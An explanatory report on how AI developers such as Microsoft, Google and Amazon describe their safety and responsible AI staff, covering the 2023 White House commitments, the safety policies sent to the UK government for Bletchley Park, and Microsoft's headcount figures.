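# How AI companies describe their safety staff in transparency reports and government submissions

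## What the documents are and how to read a staffing claim

AI companies employ people to find out how their systems could cause harm and to prevent it. Some test models for dangerous abilities before release. Others write the rules on what a chatbot may produce, investigate abuse by users, or study how to keep more capable future systems under human control. Since 2023 the large developers have described this work in public reports and in papers for governments, often giving staff numbers. Over the same period some of them, including Microsoft, broke up safety or ethics teams. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) notes that the company had closed an Ethics and Society team the year before, amid layoffs that also hit trust and safety teams at Meta and Google.

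Companies have no standard terms for safety staff. "Responsible AI" usually means work on fairness, safety, privacy, transparency and accountability in products. "Frontier safety" is narrower and concerns severe risks from the most capable models, such as help with building weapons or loss of human control. "Trust and safety", a term from social media, refers to the staff who keep abuse and harmful content off a service. One company's total may include all of these groups and another's only some, so the totals are rarely comparable.

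### The kinds of document

A transparency report is a company's own periodic account of how it governs AI. Microsoft promised in July 2023 to publish one every year, and the first, Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), came out the following May. No law required the report, and Microsoft presented it as going beyond what it had promised the US government. Brad Smith, the company's president, and Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, signed the foreword and addressed it to the public, private organisations, non-profits and governing bodies. The people who vouch for the report therefore also lead the programme it describes. The third edition, Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), again opens with a foreword by Crampton.

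Google's nearest equivalent is a progress report on its AI Principles, the company's published statement of how it means to develop AI. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) followed a voluntary risk-management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its *Progress Report* (2026) set out the company's governance under seven headings of its own, from research to "governance forums". The signatories come from the same part of the company as Microsoft's. Laurie Richardson, vice president for trust and safety, wrote the 2026 foreword. She and Helen King, vice president of responsibility at the AI lab Google DeepMind, announced the report in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (2026), which gave its purpose as sharing how Google applies the principles to its products and research.

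In a safety framework, a company publishes rules for testing its most capable models and for what it will do when a model reaches a risk threshold. Google's Frontier Safety Framework is organized around "Critical Capability Levels", the points at which a model without safeguards could pose severe risks. Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025 and revised it in early 2026, partly to match new regulation, so regulators are now among its intended readers. These frameworks tend to describe staff by role, such as who must see a test result and who decides what happens next. Outsiders do some checking, but mostly of the models. For its Gemini 3 model, Google gave early access to the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and obtained assessments from independent firms such as Apollo Research. These tests do not show how many people at Google work on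 safeguards or what those people can decide.

Someone outside the company chooses the subject of a government submission. Before the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, for example, the UK government asked leading companies for their safety policies. Company leaders also answer legislators in hearings, and some companies report to international bodies. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a reporting scheme for the G7 governments' code of conduct for AI developers. Most of these disclosures are voluntary, but the law requires a few, such as the information about training data covered by California's AB 2013. A government can ask follow-up questions, which readers of an annual report usually cannot, though an official is not always assigned to do so.

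### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted eight voluntary commitments. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists them as adversarial testing ("red-teaming"), information sharing, security for model files, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, labels for AI-generated media, public reporting, research on societal risks, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple joined in July 2024.

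The commitments mention safety staff once, in the seventh, on societal risks: "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The same sentence also covers safety research, privacy, protecting children and proactively managing risk. The drafters did not define these teams, say what empowering them involves, or set a minimum for people, money or authority. Several other commitments mention particular models and apply only to those more powerful than any then on the market. The staffing clause mentions no models, so on a plain reading it covers the whole company at all times.

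In the same text, the companies promised to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures, and to publish a report with each significant new model covering safety evaluations, limitations, societal effects and adversarial test results. They did not promise to disclose how many people do the work. A company that describes its review process is doing roughly what it promised in 2023. Staff totals go beyond that promise, so a company can stop publishing them without breaking it.

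Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete" in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The Associated Press reported the same day, in a story PBS ran as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), that the companies had accepted some outside oversight but the commitments did not detail who would audit the technology or hold anyone accountable. Both descriptions fit parts of the text. The red-teaming commitment names biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks, and a reader can check a company's tests against that list. The commitments have no comparable list for staff. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found that nobody had set up a mechanism to monitor the commitments, and called the seventh the clearest example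 of vague wording. To score it, they had to create their own test, which a company passes if it explicitly identifies a trust and safety team and its documents indicate that the team has adequate resources, authority to address risks, or both. Two of the sixteen signatories passed.

### Headcount, review process and mandate

Most of what companies write about safety staff falls into one of three categories. One is the headcount claim, which gives the number of people who work on a task, whether or not it is their whole job. For example, Microsoft said in the 2024 report that its "responsible AI community" had grown from 350 to over 400 members.

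A review-process claim describes what staff do, either by setting out the checks a product must go through or by giving the number of checks that took place. Google reported over 350 exercises by its Content Adversarial Red Team in 2025. For July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft reported nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, and more than 450 reviews of "Sensitive Uses", meaning uses that could affect a person's legal status, life opportunities, safety or human rights.

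Counts of reviews are less precise than they look. Microsoft describes its 2,500 in three ways within one document: as product and feature reviews, as releases that it "assessed", and as cases that employees submitted for expert guidance. Assessing a release and answering a request for guidance can take very different amounts of work. Microsoft also says that employees answer a small set of factual questions, and a system then automatically routes them to the relevant requirements. This may be a sensible way to reserve scarce expert time for risky cases, but it means that readers cannot tell from the number of reviews how much scrutiny took place or how often a review changed the product.

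A mandate claim describes what a team is formally charged with doing, especially its decision rights, meaning its formal power to delay, change or stop a release. Most of the information is in the verbs. Google writes that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases", so the forum can presumably also refuse them. Google's AGI Futures Council, a group of senior managers and board members that considers the long-term effects of artificial general intelligence, "provides perspectives and recommendations", which leaves the decision with someone else. Microsoft says that its Office of Responsible AI works with product teams "to provide guidance" under the Sensitive Uses programme. This is closer to advice, although a company can attach binding requirements to advice. Even the Launch Review forum's power remains unclear, because Google's passage does not name the forum's members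 or any release it turned down.

A company can truthfully make one of these claims while looking poor on the others. A safety staff of four hundred may have no power over a launch date, and a committee of five with a real veto would add little to a headcount.

### Five questions for any claim

For almost any of these statements, it helps to know whom the company counts, out of how many people, and on what date. It also helps to know what decision rights those people have and whether the same measure appears the next year.

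A staffing total usually depends most on who is counted. In *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023), Microsoft reported nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. It said the rest had such responsibilities "as a core part of their jobs", which could mean one day a week or four.

A company's safety headcount can rise while the working time its staff spend on safety falls. Suppose a company reports 300 people working on safety, of whom 100 do nothing else and 200 give it one day a week. One day in five is a fifth of a job, so the 200 contribute 40 full-time equivalents, a measure that counts staff by working time. The company has 100 + 40 = 140 full-time equivalents, less than half its headcount. If over a year it loses 20 of the full-time people and asks another 60 employees to give one day a week, its headcount rises 13 per cent to 340, but its full-time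 equivalents fall to 80 + 52 = 132. The company could truthfully announce growth, and a former employee could truthfully tell a journalist that the safety effort had shrunk.

The advocacy group Center for AI Policy made the most direct attempt to supply a denominator in *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024). Microsoft had said that 400 people worked on responsible AI, more than half of them full time. The group assumed this amounted to 300 full-time equivalents and divided by 7,133, an outside estimate of the company's AI employees in March 2023, to get a share of about 4 per cent. The two figures are months apart, and the share would be far smaller if measured against Microsoft's whole workforce. Still, the percentage shows how large the responsible AI staff is relative to the company's AI workforce, which the headcount alone does not.

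The Center also asked what the 400 work on, and objected that a prototype Excel add-in that helps users assess AI-generated code looks more like market research than safety research. That raises a fair question about what counts as responsible AI. The Center also cited "accelerating scientific discovery" as the responsible AI team's work, but Microsoft's report described it as a goal of projects by university researchers with access to the company's models.

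A report describes a period that is already over. Microsoft's May 2024 report gave growth for the second half of 2023, so a cut in February 2024 would not have affected that figure. Companies also use different reporting years. Google's 350 exercises cover calendar 2025 and Microsoft's 2,500 reviews cover the twelve months from July 2025, so the two periods overlap by only six months.

A safety team's decision-making power is the hardest thing to establish from a company's own documents, because a formal power may go unused for years. The best evidence is a release that the company delayed or changed because a named team objected. Without such a case, it helps to know who can overrule the team and whether that person is also responsible for meeting the launch date.

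When a company changes what it counts, readers can no longer follow the trend. Microsoft listed the rise from 350 people to over 400 among the key takeaways of its 2024 report. Its key takeaways for 2026 gave the numbers of reviews but no staff total. There can be good reasons for such a switch, since reviews are closer to the work than headcount.

### Central teams and embedded staff

A central team is a unit with its own manager and staff whose main job is safety or ethics. Embedded staff do safety work inside product or research teams and report to those teams' managers. When a company closes a central team, it may be cutting the work or moving the same people closer to the products. Press reports tend to assume a cut, while company statements tend to assume a move.

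Neowin's *Microsoft goes into more detail on how it plans to regulate* quotes the company's explanation that it had moved former members of its Ethics and Society team into user research and design teams, and had then wound down the remainder, which affected seven people. Microsoft said the decision was guided by its experience of which structures best spread responsible AI practices across the company. The argument has some force, because a specialist who works alongside designers can object early in a feature's design, and one small unit cannot attend every design meeting at a company of Microsoft's size.

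The argument against embedding safety specialists in product teams is that they may lose independence. An embedded specialist's manager usually has a product to ship and also controls the specialist's time, pay and promotion. Microsoft appears to accept this argument for the riskiest work, since its 2024 report provides for experts independent of the product team to red-team high-risk generative applications. Its 2026 report describes responsible AI "champions" in the product groups alongside a central red team and a central office. Google's statement that its responsible development approach is "fully embedded" in product development and research is easy to misread as a claim about staffing, because a company could embed an approach with very few specialists.

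Suppose the invented company closes a central team made up of 40 of its original 100 full-time people. Ten of them leave the company and thirty move into product groups. If the thirty still spend all their time on safety, the full-time equivalents drop from 140 to 130. If their new managers leave them two days a week for it, the total drops by a fifth, to 112. The headcount is 290 in both cases.

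To tell whether a safety team's work has been relocated or reduced, an outsider would want to know how many members moved to other teams, how many left the company, and what share of their time those who moved spend on safety six months or a year later. Job titles and reporting lines also help. Vacancies do too, because a company that has relocated a function keeps hiring for it. If the old team had to approve launches, someone should now have that authority, and the company should be able to name the post. Press counts of departures omit transfers, and a company's statement that the work continues doesn't show how much time staff spend on it. The most useful single disclosure would be the number of full-time equivalents working on safety before and after the change, counted using the same definition.

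## The safety policies seven companies gave the UK government in 2023

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the UK's Technology Secretary, asked the leading AI developers to publish their safety policies before the international AI safety summit that the UK was hosting at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Most of the policies appeared on 27 October. Every company had the same subjects to cover, so the policies are easier to compare than the companies' own reports.

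### Nine areas, and none on staff

The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) in two parts. A short page lists the nine areas the government had asked about and links to each company's answer. A long paper sets out suggested practices, to help people judge the answers.

The nine areas are responsible capability scaling (rules for what a company does as its models become more capable), model evaluations and red teaming, model reporting and information sharing, security controls, including those for model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), a reporting structure for vulnerabilities, identifiers for AI-generated material, research on AI risks, preventing and monitoring misuse, and controls on training data.

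None of the UK's nine areas covers staffing. Six match commitments that companies had already made at the White House in July, though one matches only partly. The partly matching area corresponds to the seventh commitment, which mentions trust and safety teams, but it covers only research and suggests four practices: doing safety research, building defensive tools, working with outside researchers, and publishing the results.

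Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) reproduces the government's questions along with the company's answers. Officials asked for the framework each company uses to make decisions about increasingly capable models, including "the conditions under which you'd consider it unsafe to continue AI deployment", but not who makes those decisions. They asked for "technical and governance processes (including response times)" on vulnerabilities and misuse, and how companies measure whether their misuse monitoring works. They also asked about research support in the form of computing power, model access and money. A company could have answered every question in full without naming an accountable person or giving the size of a team.

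In the accompanying paper, the UK government went further. It suggested that a company's board sign off its capability scaling policy, with "named individual accountability for key decisions", and that companies separate roles within risk management so that the same people do not both take a risk and assess it. It also suggested that companies tell governments "which teams and individuals are involved" at each stage of managing risk, and update them on internal governance about every twelve months. Companies could decide in advance who must approve withdrawing a model that people are misusing. When releasing a model, they could disclose the "time and resources spent" on evaluating it and the evaluators' expertise and independence.

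Most of this concerns decision-making authority, and a company that followed all of it would have told outsiders a good deal about who can stop a release. The passage on time and resources comes closest to staffing, but it applies to the evaluation of a single model, and a company could satisfy it with a sentence about hours or computing costs. The government did not suggest a headcount, a safety budget or a minimum team size anywhere in the paper.

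The government called the paper a "potential menu", wrote that companies were best placed to judge which suggestions applied to them, and said it was not suggesting any particular combination. It had shown the paper to the companies before publication but did not say how long before. So when the companies wrote their answers, they may have known that the government thought named accountability was good practice, but nobody had asked them about it directly.

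The UK government's press notice of 27 October, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, lists six companies: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The policy page lists a seventh, Inflection, a start-up that had also signed the White House commitments. Inflection answered late. Its *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) is dated 30 October in AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards smarter-than-human AI as a threat to human survival, called Inflection "a late addition to the list" in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*. The government evidently added Inflection to the policy page without changing the page's original date of 27 October. The two outside reviews of the answers cover only six companies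 because Inflection was late.

### What Amazon and Microsoft wrote about their people

Amazon and Microsoft, both large cloud providers that sell access to other companies' models as well as their own, replied at length. Their answers differ greatly on who does the safety work and who makes the decisions.

| | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Named teams | "dedicated AWS Trust & Safety team"; a central security team that attacks new services before release | AI Red Team; Office of Responsible AI; seven security groups, in a footnote |
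| Headcount of safety staff | Nothing stated, beyond "a large number" of penetration testers | Nothing stated |
| Review bodies | Security review before launch; no named board or committee for model releases | Deployment Safety Board, joint with OpenAI; Responsible AI Council |
| Decision rights | Significant security risks "must be mitigated before services are allowed to launch" | Capability thresholds "act as a trigger to review models"; nothing stated on who can refuse a release |
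| Resources | Sums for outside research and scholarships; nothing stated on spending on its own safety staff | 125 outside research projects; nothing stated on spending on its own safety staff |

Amazon's answer gives a total for only one group of employees, the "thousands of engineers" committed to machine learning. The company wrote that it has many qualified penetration testers, who attack systems to find weaknesses, and that it also hires outside firms. It did not say how large its Trust & Safety team is.

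Amazon did describe the team's purpose. The team belongs to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, and investigates reports from third parties that a customer has broken the rules. It sorts the reports, escalates them where necessary and follows them through to a resolution. It also lends specialists to red-teaming exercises. The mandate is fairly precise and mostly reactive, since the team's main work begins with a complaint.

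Amazon uses automated filters to detect misuse on Bedrock, the service that gives customers access to its Titan models and to models from companies such as Anthropic. The filters check what customers type and what the models return, assign a type of harm to anything suspicious, and block it if it breaks a policy. Amazon wrote that this process "is automated and does not involve human review" of either. It may compile the filter results into anonymous statistics, and it can ask a customer for information or suspend the account. Customers with confidential data will probably like this. But outsiders can learn little about how well Amazon spots misuse on Bedrock from the size of its trust and safety team, because people get involved only after the software has found a pattern or someone has reported one.

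Amazon's rule on security risks is the closest thing to a veto in its answer. Before a new product or significant feature launches, AWS reviews it and tests it by attacking it, and the company must fix any significant security risk it finds. The rule's force depends on enforcement, but Amazon did not identify who decides whether a risk is significant or whether a fix is good enough. The rule also concerns security, meaning the ways an attacker could get into or subvert the service, so a model that would competently help someone plan a crime can still pass the review.

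Amazon said less about that other kind of risk. Asked when it would consider it unsafe to continue, it replied that its Titan models posed no added safety risk compared with a baseline such as access to the internet. It then listed three problems that scientists would have to solve before anyone could measure capabilities objectively, the first being the lack of a shared definition of a capability. These were fair points about the science of 2023, but they did not answer the question or set a threshold that any team could enforce.

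Microsoft's 24-page document has far more about governance. Microsoft relied on OpenAI for the most capable models and advised that the two companies' answers "should be read together". The two had run a joint Deployment Safety Board since 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one went to the board before its first release or before Microsoft built it into a product. Teams from both companies prepared detailed records of the risks they had found, measured and reduced. The board had reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4. Microsoft then ran its own safety review of each finished product.

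Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, chaired the company's Responsible AI Council. Microsoft described the council's job as confronting "difficult questions". Below the council, each product group had designated leads and "Champs" who worked with a responsible vice president and the central Office of Responsible AI. The AI Red Team, set up in 2018, was independent of the groups that built models and products.

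Microsoft's answer therefore includes named bodies, named chairs for one of them, and a fixed point at which a review has to happen. Microsoft did not say who sat on the Deployment Safety Board, whether the board could block a release or only comment on it, or what happened when the two companies disagreed. How they handled disagreements mattered more than usual because one company was selling the other's models. Microsoft also did not mention any model that the board had delayed or changed. Independent red teaming for every high-risk generative AI product was still a plan in October 2023, when Microsoft wrote that it was "implementing processes to ensure" it. Its 2024 transparency report does provide for that testing.

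The missing headcount in Microsoft's submission is odd, because the company had published a figure of nearly 350 people in May 2023, in a post it cited in a footnote to the submission's paragraph on the Responsible AI Council. Microsoft most likely left the number out because nobody had asked for it and it didn't fit naturally under any of the nine headings.

Neither company gave response times either, although the government had asked for them. Amazon promised to investigate all vulnerability reports "quickly", and Microsoft said it handles the most severe ones first. Response times can help show whether a team has enough people for its workload, and a company cannot easily improve them by counting more generously, as it can with a headcount. Microsoft also listed its rewards for outsiders who find flaws, up to $15,000 in a new programme for AI products.

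When the companies gave figures for resources, these were mostly for people outside the company. Amazon listed a three-year, $20 million programme on fairness in AI, funded jointly with the US National Science Foundation, and a fairness track of about $1 million in its research awards. Microsoft reported 125 new projects at 75 institutions in 13 countries, in a grant programme that covered AI's scientific uses as well as its alignment with human goals. University grants are easy to report because each has a recipient, an amount and an announcement. These figures don't show whether either company's own safety staff were growing or shrinking.

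### Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection

Google DeepMind mentioned teams mainly when discussing security. In a passage that MIRI quoted, it described central security teams, a Detection & Response team that watches Google's products and systems around the clock, "a dedicated team for insider threat and abuse" and several red teams. These are established Google-wide teams, and they cover DeepMind's models because Google stores and trains them. Matthew Gray, who read the policies with Soares, summed up much of the answer as an assurance that Google has long experience and deserves trust.

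Under training data, Google DeepMind described another team. Its researchers must submit a request to a dedicated data team before using a dataset, for instance to train a frontier model. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, identifies this as a novel policy. It is notable because it gives a particular team a role before the work starts. If the data team can reject requests, it has a more concrete decision right than most of those in the submissions, though that right covers data and has no direct bearing on the release of a finished model.

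OpenAI was the most open about an unsolved problem. It wrote that its current methods for keeping models in line with human intentions "will not work for superintelligence", because people could not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. It set out a plan, which it called superalignment, to solve this within four years. Gray thought the plan "wildly unrealistic" but was grateful for a prediction that could be proved wrong. OpenAI had also announced a new team for its rules on dangerous capabilities, which it called a Risk-Informed Development Policy, but had not yet published the policy.

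Anthropic was the only company that had already published such rules, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Gray, its weak spot was security, because it could not point to decades of practice, as the older companies could, and relied on its past calls for stronger controls across the industry.

The same staffing question can mean different things at different companies. Meta, for example, releases the weights of its main language models, so anyone can run them on their own machines. The government observed in its paper that developers who do this have less oversight of how people use their models and cannot use many measures against misuse. A company that runs a model on its own computers can employ people to look for abuse and close accounts, but a downloaded model has no account to close. Meta did poorly in the reviewers' scores for preventing misuse, at least partly because of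 how it releases models, and more staff would have done little about that.

Inflection's policy drew the least scrutiny because it arrived last. According to AGORA's machine-generated summary, which an editor has not yet checked, the company scales up its models in phases, evaluates them before deployment, monitors them after launch and supports global governance. These practices closely follow the government's nine areas.

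Most of the named teams with a clear job in these answers work on security. Gray distinguished making it hard for outsiders to steal data from not releasing a dangerous system, and noted that the two need different skills. Large technology companies had employed security staff for decades before chatbots became a concern, and those teams have established names, duties and hours. Frontier safety teams were new in 2023, and some were only weeks old. A long list of teams in one of these answers therefore reflects the company's age and size more than its effort on the risks the summit was about.

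### How outsiders marked the answers

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge published the review by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues before the summit opened. The 15 reviewers were Ó hÉigeartaigh, eight co-authors and six anonymous scorers, with backgrounds in AI safety, regulation, forecasting and security. They scored each company on the 42 practices in the government's paper, giving two points if its written policy met the practice, one if it perhaps did, and none if it did not. At least two people assigned and checked every score. The reviewers converted each company's total, out of a possible 84 points, into a percentage and a letter grade.

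Soares and Gray at MIRI each ranked the companies by his own judgement of how seriously each company took the danger, without a scoring sheet. Soares said he had skimmed the policies.

| Company | Score from Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues | Grade | Soares's rank | Gray's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | 1 | 1= |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | 3 | 3 |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | 4 | 4 |
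| OpenAI | 74% | C | 2 | 1= |
| Amazon | 58% | E | 5 | 5 |
| Meta | 48% | F | 6 | 6 |

The two methods give the same results at the bottom of the table and nearly the same at the top. In the middle, OpenAI is one point out of 84, or about 1.2 per cent, behind the two companies above it. One scorer's doubt about one practice could produce that gap. Soares said he would have given all the companies an F.

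Both reviews contain small errors. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues wrote that Amazon lost points on information sharing because it mentioned neither risk management nor model cards, the short documents that describe a model's uses and limits. Amazon does discuss risk management, though in its answer on testing, and it describes "AI Service Cards" that serve a similar purpose, with one in preparation for Titan. Correcting this would not have changed the order. The area's three practices carry at most six points in total, and six more points would have lifted Amazon to about 65 per cent, still well behind OpenAI. Gray wrote that Microsoft "never once brings up biorisks", but Microsoft did write that outside experts would test its own future high-capability models for dangers that included biosecurity. This is one clause in 24 pages, so Gray's impression of Microsoft's priorities may still be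 right.

The percentages have a broader problem. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues called the 42 items best practices that companies "should be following", although the government had called them a menu. The companies had also been answering nine questions, not addressing the 42 practices, so they lost marks for omitting things nobody had asked them to include. The scores are useful as a measure of how much each company had disclosed against an ambitious list. The reviewers said that theirs was a rapid review, asked for criticism, and published their spreadsheet so that others could change the marks.

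Neither review examined staffing. The closest item in the Leverhulme scoring is one of its 42 practices, on "robust internal accountability and governance mechanisms". It covers board approval, named individuals, separated roles and checks by outsiders, and is worth two points, or 2.4 per cent of the total. A company that named nobody would have lost at most two points. In their remarks on Microsoft, the reviewers wrote that it "simply refers" to OpenAI's unfinished policy on capability scaling, and did not mention the Deployment Safety Board or the Responsible AI Council, which Microsoft describes in the same section of its answer.

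The reviewers found that none of the six companies met the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse, which includes being able to withdraw a model quickly. This bears on decision rights because the government had suggested, under the same practice, that companies make clear whose approval a withdrawal needs. The companies may have missed it for other reasons, since it also covers technical preparations and warnings to customers. Even so, three months after the White House promises of empowered teams, six leading developers had not persuaded a sympathetic panel that they were ready to withdraw a model in an emergency. The only practice that all six met was "Conduct research to advance AI safety", which the reviewers suspected was too vague to mean much.

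Soares objected to the exercise as a whole more than to any one answer. He thought most of the government's requests were reasonable and that collecting policies was useful, but he gave little weight to what companies write about their own precautions, including "the expertise of their red teams". He wanted governments to appoint a panel of independent actuaries to judge how dangerous each company's work was, instead of relying on the company's own account. Gray came to a similar view for practical reasons. Unless a company argued with the questions or said something foolish, he wrote, "there isn't actually much to evaluate", and he wondered whether a top reward of $15,000 for finding a flaw was really different from one of $20,000.

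Their complaint applies more strongly to staff than to most of the subjects in the request. Outsiders can test a content filter, try to break a model or look up a reward scheme, but to check a claim about a team they have to get inside the company or talk to people who have left it. The 2023 answers contained no number to check, so when a company later closed or reorganised a team, the government had nothing on file from Bletchley to compare it with.

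### Amazon and Inflection after the summit

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from 2 November, lists Amazon Web Services and Inflection AI among the companies at Bletchley Park. After that, their records of writing safety policies differ.

Amazon told the government that it intended to take part in programmes for sharing information about frontier risks across the industry. It later followed through, at least by joining the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in July 2023 to work on the safety of the most capable models. Meta joined at the same time.

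It also addressed when it would stop development, which its earlier answer had left out, by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments with 15 other companies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AWSInsider's *Amazon Joins Microsoft, Google in Putting Limits on Its AI Tech* (2024) described this as a pledge to "kill development" of new systems that cross a certain risk threshold. Many signatories also agreed to publish a safety framework. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) summarised current thinking on how to write one and set out three core areas: identifying and assessing risk, reducing risk, and governance. Governance was thus one of three main areas by early 2025, whereas in the government's 2023 paper internal governance had been one of seven practices under the first of nine headings.

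Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, which followed from the Seoul commitments, sets "Critical Capability Thresholds", the points at which a model could cause severe harm to public safety, and describes automated and human tests for reaching them. In 2023 Amazon had declined to supply thresholds of this kind, arguing that the science was not ready. If a model crosses one, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards". This gives the job to the people building the model, who know it best but also have the most to gain from shipping it. For a risk this large, it is at least as important who approves the safeguards.

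Amazon's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* is its later return under the OECD's reporting scheme for the G7 code of conduct. It again includes the Trust & Safety team, along with a Fraud team and a Cyber Threat Intelligence team that tracks dozens of groups of attackers. In 2023, Amazon had described the Trust & Safety team mainly as investigating other people's reports. In the later return, that team and the Fraud team detect abuse on the AWS cloud themselves, through "automated and human monitoring" as well as outside reports. The Trust & Safety team's job may have grown, or Amazon may only have described it more fully. The two accounts don't include staff numbers, so they don't show which is true.

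More companies have published rules since Bletchley. In October 2023, Anthropic was the only one of the six reviewed companies with a policy on capability scaling. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, later counted twelve developers with frontier safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, written when Anthropic's policy was at version 2.2. The twelve include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Inflection, the seventh company on the UK's page, is not among them, and METR does not count its October 2023 policy as an existing example.

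## Microsoft's count of people working on responsible AI

Microsoft left staff numbers out of its answer to the UK government, but it has published two counts of the people working on responsible AI. It reported nearly 350 on 1 May 2023 and over 400 in May 2024. Taken at face value, the two counts show a larger increase in working time than in headcount. But Microsoft did not explain in either document who it counted, and its later descriptions of how it governs AI give no total to compare with these.

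### The closure and the first count

Microsoft's first count, of 350 people, appeared in a blog post that also defended the closure of its Ethics and Society team. Platformer, a technology newsletter, had reported the closure in March 2023. Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, wrote the post a few weeks later, after a summit on generative AI where people had often asked her how Microsoft did responsible AI and "How well placed are you to meet this moment?" She gave the count as part of her answer. Two paragraphs later, she acknowledged that the closure had drawn "considerable attention".

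She said team members moved into design work in 2022, the year Microsoft also invested in the group responsible for Azure OpenAI Service, which gives customers access to models such as GPT-4. The closure that followed affected the seven people who were left.

The figure of seven covers only the last step. Microsoft did not say how many people had moved in 2022 or how large the team was before then, so the post does not show what share of the team moved to other jobs. If twenty people had moved first, the seven would have been about a quarter of the original team. If only three had moved, the seven would have been 70 per cent of it. The claim that Microsoft had relocated the work would be much stronger in the first case.

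Seven people are 2 per cent of 350. If all seven worked on responsible AI full time and had already left the count, the full-time group would have shrunk by about 5 per cent, from 136 to the 129 that Microsoft reported. The specialists who moved to design teams could have stayed in the total of 350 even if they now spent much less time on responsible AI.

Crampton also argued for the new structure on its merits, writing that a "single team or a single discipline" responsible for ethical AI was not going to meet the company's objectives. Microsoft had instead copied the way it managed privacy, security and accessibility, with leaders and "champions" in the business groups. The count of 350 suited her argument, since a company that spreads a task across many jobs will report more people than one that gives it to a single team.

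She also committed Microsoft to hiring new people, assigning more of its staff to responsible AI full time, training others, and reporting on its progress "in the coming months". These commitments were fairly specific for a blog post, and a reader could check at least some of them a year later.

### From 350 to over 400

In its 2024 report, Microsoft said its responsible AI community grew by 16.6 per cent in the second half of 2023. On a base of 350, that is a gain of about 58 people, to 408. Microsoft had also given 350 as the figure for 1 May, so either the community barely grew in May and June or the company reused the May count as its baseline. The result is about the same either way.

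The number of full-time staff grew much more than the community as a whole. In May 2023 the 129 full-time staff made up 37 per cent of the community. A year later Microsoft wrote that more than half of the members focused on responsible AI full time, which is at least 205 people in a community of 408.

| | May 2023 | May 2024 report | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People working on responsible AI | 350 | 408 | +58 |
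| Full time | 129 | at least 205 | at least +76 |
| Part of a wider job | 221 | at most 203 | at least −18 |

The full-time group grew by at least 59 per cent, more than three times as fast as the community as a whole. The part-time group shrank, so at least 18 part-time members must have switched to full-time work or dropped out of the count. This fits Crampton's promise to assign more people full time and Bloomberg Law's report that the additions included existing employees. Moving an engineer from another job adds as much working time to responsible AI as hiring a new one, but the company's workforce stays the same size and another project loses an engineer.

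Microsoft did not say how much time the part-time members gave, so the growth in full-time equivalents can only be estimated roughly. If they gave one day a week, the total rose from about 173 to 246, or by 42 per cent. If they gave half their time, it rose from about 240 to 307, or by 28 per cent. The increase falls to the published 16.6 per cent only if the part-time members already worked on almost nothing else. The headcount in Microsoft's key takeaways therefore probably understated the growth in effort in 2023, whereas critics usually suspect such figures of overstating it.

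The main reason for caution is that Microsoft changed its wording between the two documents. In 2023 the 129 people were "dedicated to it full time", and the others had responsible AI duties as a core part of their jobs. In 2024 Microsoft wrote that more than half of the community "focus on responsible AI full-time", and it no longer described the rest. It also reported growth in "the number of full-time employees who work on" central infrastructure, red teaming and launch checks. That phrase could mean people who do nothing else, or people with full-time contracts. If the 2024 count included engineers and security testers whom the 2023 count had left out, some of the reported growth came from the change in who was counted. The documents contain no evidence that it did, but an increase of 59 per cent in a year is large enough that a definition would have been useful.

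The additions included both embedded and central staff. By the time of its 2024 report, Microsoft had over 140 Responsible AI Champions, about a third of the community. Senior leaders choose Champions from their own organisations, so Champions are embedded staff. More than 50 of them joined the programme in 2023, and Microsoft cited the increase in Champions as one reason the community had grown. If all 50 joined in the second half of the year, they would account for most of the 58 additional people, but Microsoft did not say how many did.

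Microsoft closed a small central team in early 2023 but expanded other central work the same year, despite Crampton's argument against relying on a single team. It now wanted central staff to build testing infrastructure, red-team systems before release and check whether products were ready to launch. Former members of Ethics and Society, who had experience in user research and design, were meant to influence products from inside the product teams.

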